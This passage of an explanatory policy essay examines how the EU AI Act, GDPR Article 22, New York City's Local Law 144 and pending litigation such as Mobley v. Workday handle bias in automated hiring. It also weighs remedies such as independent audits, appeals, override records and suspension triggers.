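Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. *Standardised bias?* notes that much of the technical detail is left to standards bodies. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, which addresses missing group labels. In exceptional cases, providers and deployers may process sensitive data, such as race or health, if they cannot test for bias without it. They have to restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not oblige deployers to test for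 bias. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which may make it harder to hire an outside auditor.

The standard prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems, will fill in much of Article 10. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias that results from an algorithm's design. Its scope extends to bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer, judged by their own specification of the system, which gives companies a say in what counts as bias.

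Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what the draft would require of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Set the tolerances before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.
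5. Record all this in a "bias profile" for the technical documentation.

Setting tolerances before testing is an improvement because a provider can't stretch them to fit its results. The draft also requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable. But the provider still chooses the measure, and Napolitano points out that the bias profile is shared only between providers and authorities. A rejected applicant has no right to know which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted. Outsiders also have difficulty following how these standards are developed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to have the standards bodies work more openly.

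Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) summarizes the deployer's duty under Article 26 as choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. As written, these articles cover both the review of individual cases and the power to stop the system.

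Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, find several gaps between the two. The Act assigns oversight to individuals but not to the organization as a whole, and it does not specify how long oversight must continue. It mentions fairness only five times and never defines it in a binding article. An employer could give a well-trained recruiter authority over each rejection and still have nobody comparing the total rejections across groups.

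Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

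Human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also one way to comply with the law, as Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains for the UK version. An employer can therefore take rejections outside Article 22 by giving a recruiter real influence over them. Applicants then lose the right it gives them to contest those rejections, even if the recruiter is as biased as the software.

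According to an article published by Chambers, the UK's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* notes that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes some of the restrictions on fully automated decisions.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the impact ratios from a yearly independent audit, but it does not require them to act on the results. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that reports 0.5 has complied and can keep using the tool, although it may still be liable under other laws.

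Many employers do not publish even the ratio. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have found reasons to think the law did not apply to them.

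Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Who answers for a vendor's system

Most employers buy their screening software, so the knowledge needed to correct it is split between the employer, who knows what the job requires, and the vendor, who knows how the system works. Only the vendor can see whether the same people are being rejected by every employer that uses the software.

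An employer may buy a recruitment system from one company that contains a language model built by another. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the AI Act's requirements into questions for a recruitment system. The company that builds such a system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to oversee a system that its supplier does not fully understand.

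The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

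The committee was equally concerned that people often do not know a system took part in a decision about them, and that they lack effective ways to challenge the result. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for a duty to disclose significant uses of AI and for a single independent regulator to which people could take their concerns. The committee also wants stronger data protection rules, because having a human in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful.

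MPs and peers have proposed that high-risk systems should need approval before use and that the regulator should be able to take systems off the market, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. These proposals are not law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments.

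In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* may settle part of the question. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can apply to Workday as a vendor, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do. The ruling decided whether the case could proceed, not whether Workday discriminated. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the judge was also considering whether Workday could be liable under California law. In November, Workday asked the judge to block a class action.

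A ruling against Workday would not release its customers from liability. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk. An employer that expects to be held responsible for a system has good reason to insist on results by group and position, permission to run matched-pair tests, and a way to turn off automatic rejections before it signs a contract.

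### Whether the proposed remedies work

Reformers usually propose some combination of review before adoption, independent audits, recorded reasons, appeals and a power to suspend the system. The evidence that these measures work is uneven, and critics object that they cost too much, cause delay or become a formality.

A system is easiest to reject before adoption, when nobody has paid for it or come to depend on it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day trial of review at this stage with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. Small mixed groups considered 13 uses of AI in policing and marked each as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable.

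The participants rejected only three uses of AI outright, and all five groups that rated AI in police recruitment put it at medium risk. But all four groups that rated tools for predicting who will reoffend called them unacceptable. They objected to the idea of making such predictions, not to how well the tools made them, and automated bias detection could not have produced that objection. The focus on racial bias also led participants to ask whether each tool worked at all and who would benefit, questions that Narayanan thinks fairness audits neglect.

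The workshop shows that such a review can quickly produce clear answers, but not that a police force would follow them, since the groups had no power over any purchase. The organizers also recruited mostly people already involved in reducing racial disparities in policing, and every group considered the uses in the same order.

The AI Act will require some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a questionnaire for this assessment. A form makes the task easier and the answers simpler to compare, but staff who have already chosen a product can fill it in without reconsidering their choice. The assessment would guard against this better if someone outside the project could refuse approval.

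Audits have a stronger record when the auditor does not depend on the company. The campaign group Global Witness found that, in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw Facebook job advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw ones for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Napolitano reports that equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements was discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejects the French ruling and argues that the system looks for the people most interested in each advertisement.

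Audits that companies commission for themselves are more likely to become a formality. Dunham describes employers that ask a vendor whether its tool has passed an audit and accept the report without checking further, although pooled figures can hide adverse impact in individual jobs. Most high-risk systems under the AI Act will not undergo even a commissioned audit before launch, because their providers may do their own assessments. An audit is more useful if the auditor can choose the tests and the contract states what will happen if the system fails.

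Recording why recruiters override the system would let analysts look for faults in it. If 20 of 60 override notes mention foreign diplomas, the employer has probably found a fault that it can fix for all applicants. There is little direct evidence that such notes improve decisions, but research suggests that people follow machines less blindly when they have to answer for the result.

The design can also discourage correction if a reviewer has to explain each override but can agree with one click, because disagreeing then takes more effort. A simple precaution is to require reasons for a random share of agreements too. The employer should also compare override rates between groups, because reviewers can introduce a bias that the software did not have.

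Appeals bring in the person who knows most about the case, but they depend on that person realizing that something went wrong. Suppose the hiring system has wrongly rejected 120 people from group A and 240 from group B. If 10% of those in group A and 5% of those in group B appeal, and all of them win, the employer corrects 12 mistakes in each group, leaving 108 in group A and 228 in group B. The percentages are invented, but people with less time or less trust in the employer may well appeal less often.

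An appeal can change more than one decision. A person who had been denied credit challenged SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2023, the court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. Scoring companies could no longer assume that the lender alone was responsible. An employer can get a similar benefit on a smaller scale by sending every successful appeal to whoever investigates patterns in its decisions.

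Human review sometimes causes less delay than people fear. Two recruiters can read a sample of 120 applications in five hours, so an employer that holds its rejections until they finish sends them less than a working day late. Derek Mobley says he received his rejection after 55 minutes, and few applicants need a rejection that quickly. Delay matters much more when people are waiting for emergency care or money to pay the rent.

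The power to suspend a system works best when the organization has agreed in advance on a trigger, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 with a z of at least 1.96 in any position. Otherwise, whoever wants to stop the system has to win an argument about the threshold while the system keeps making decisions. The trigger should start a pause and an investigation, not a permanent withdrawal, because the disparity may come from a requirement that the job justifies.

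The organization also needs a replacement ready for when it suspends the system. When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. An employer might hold only the rejections, as in the online lender example, or bring in temporary staff. Without a workable alternative, managers will find it very hard to suspend the system, even when they have good reason to.
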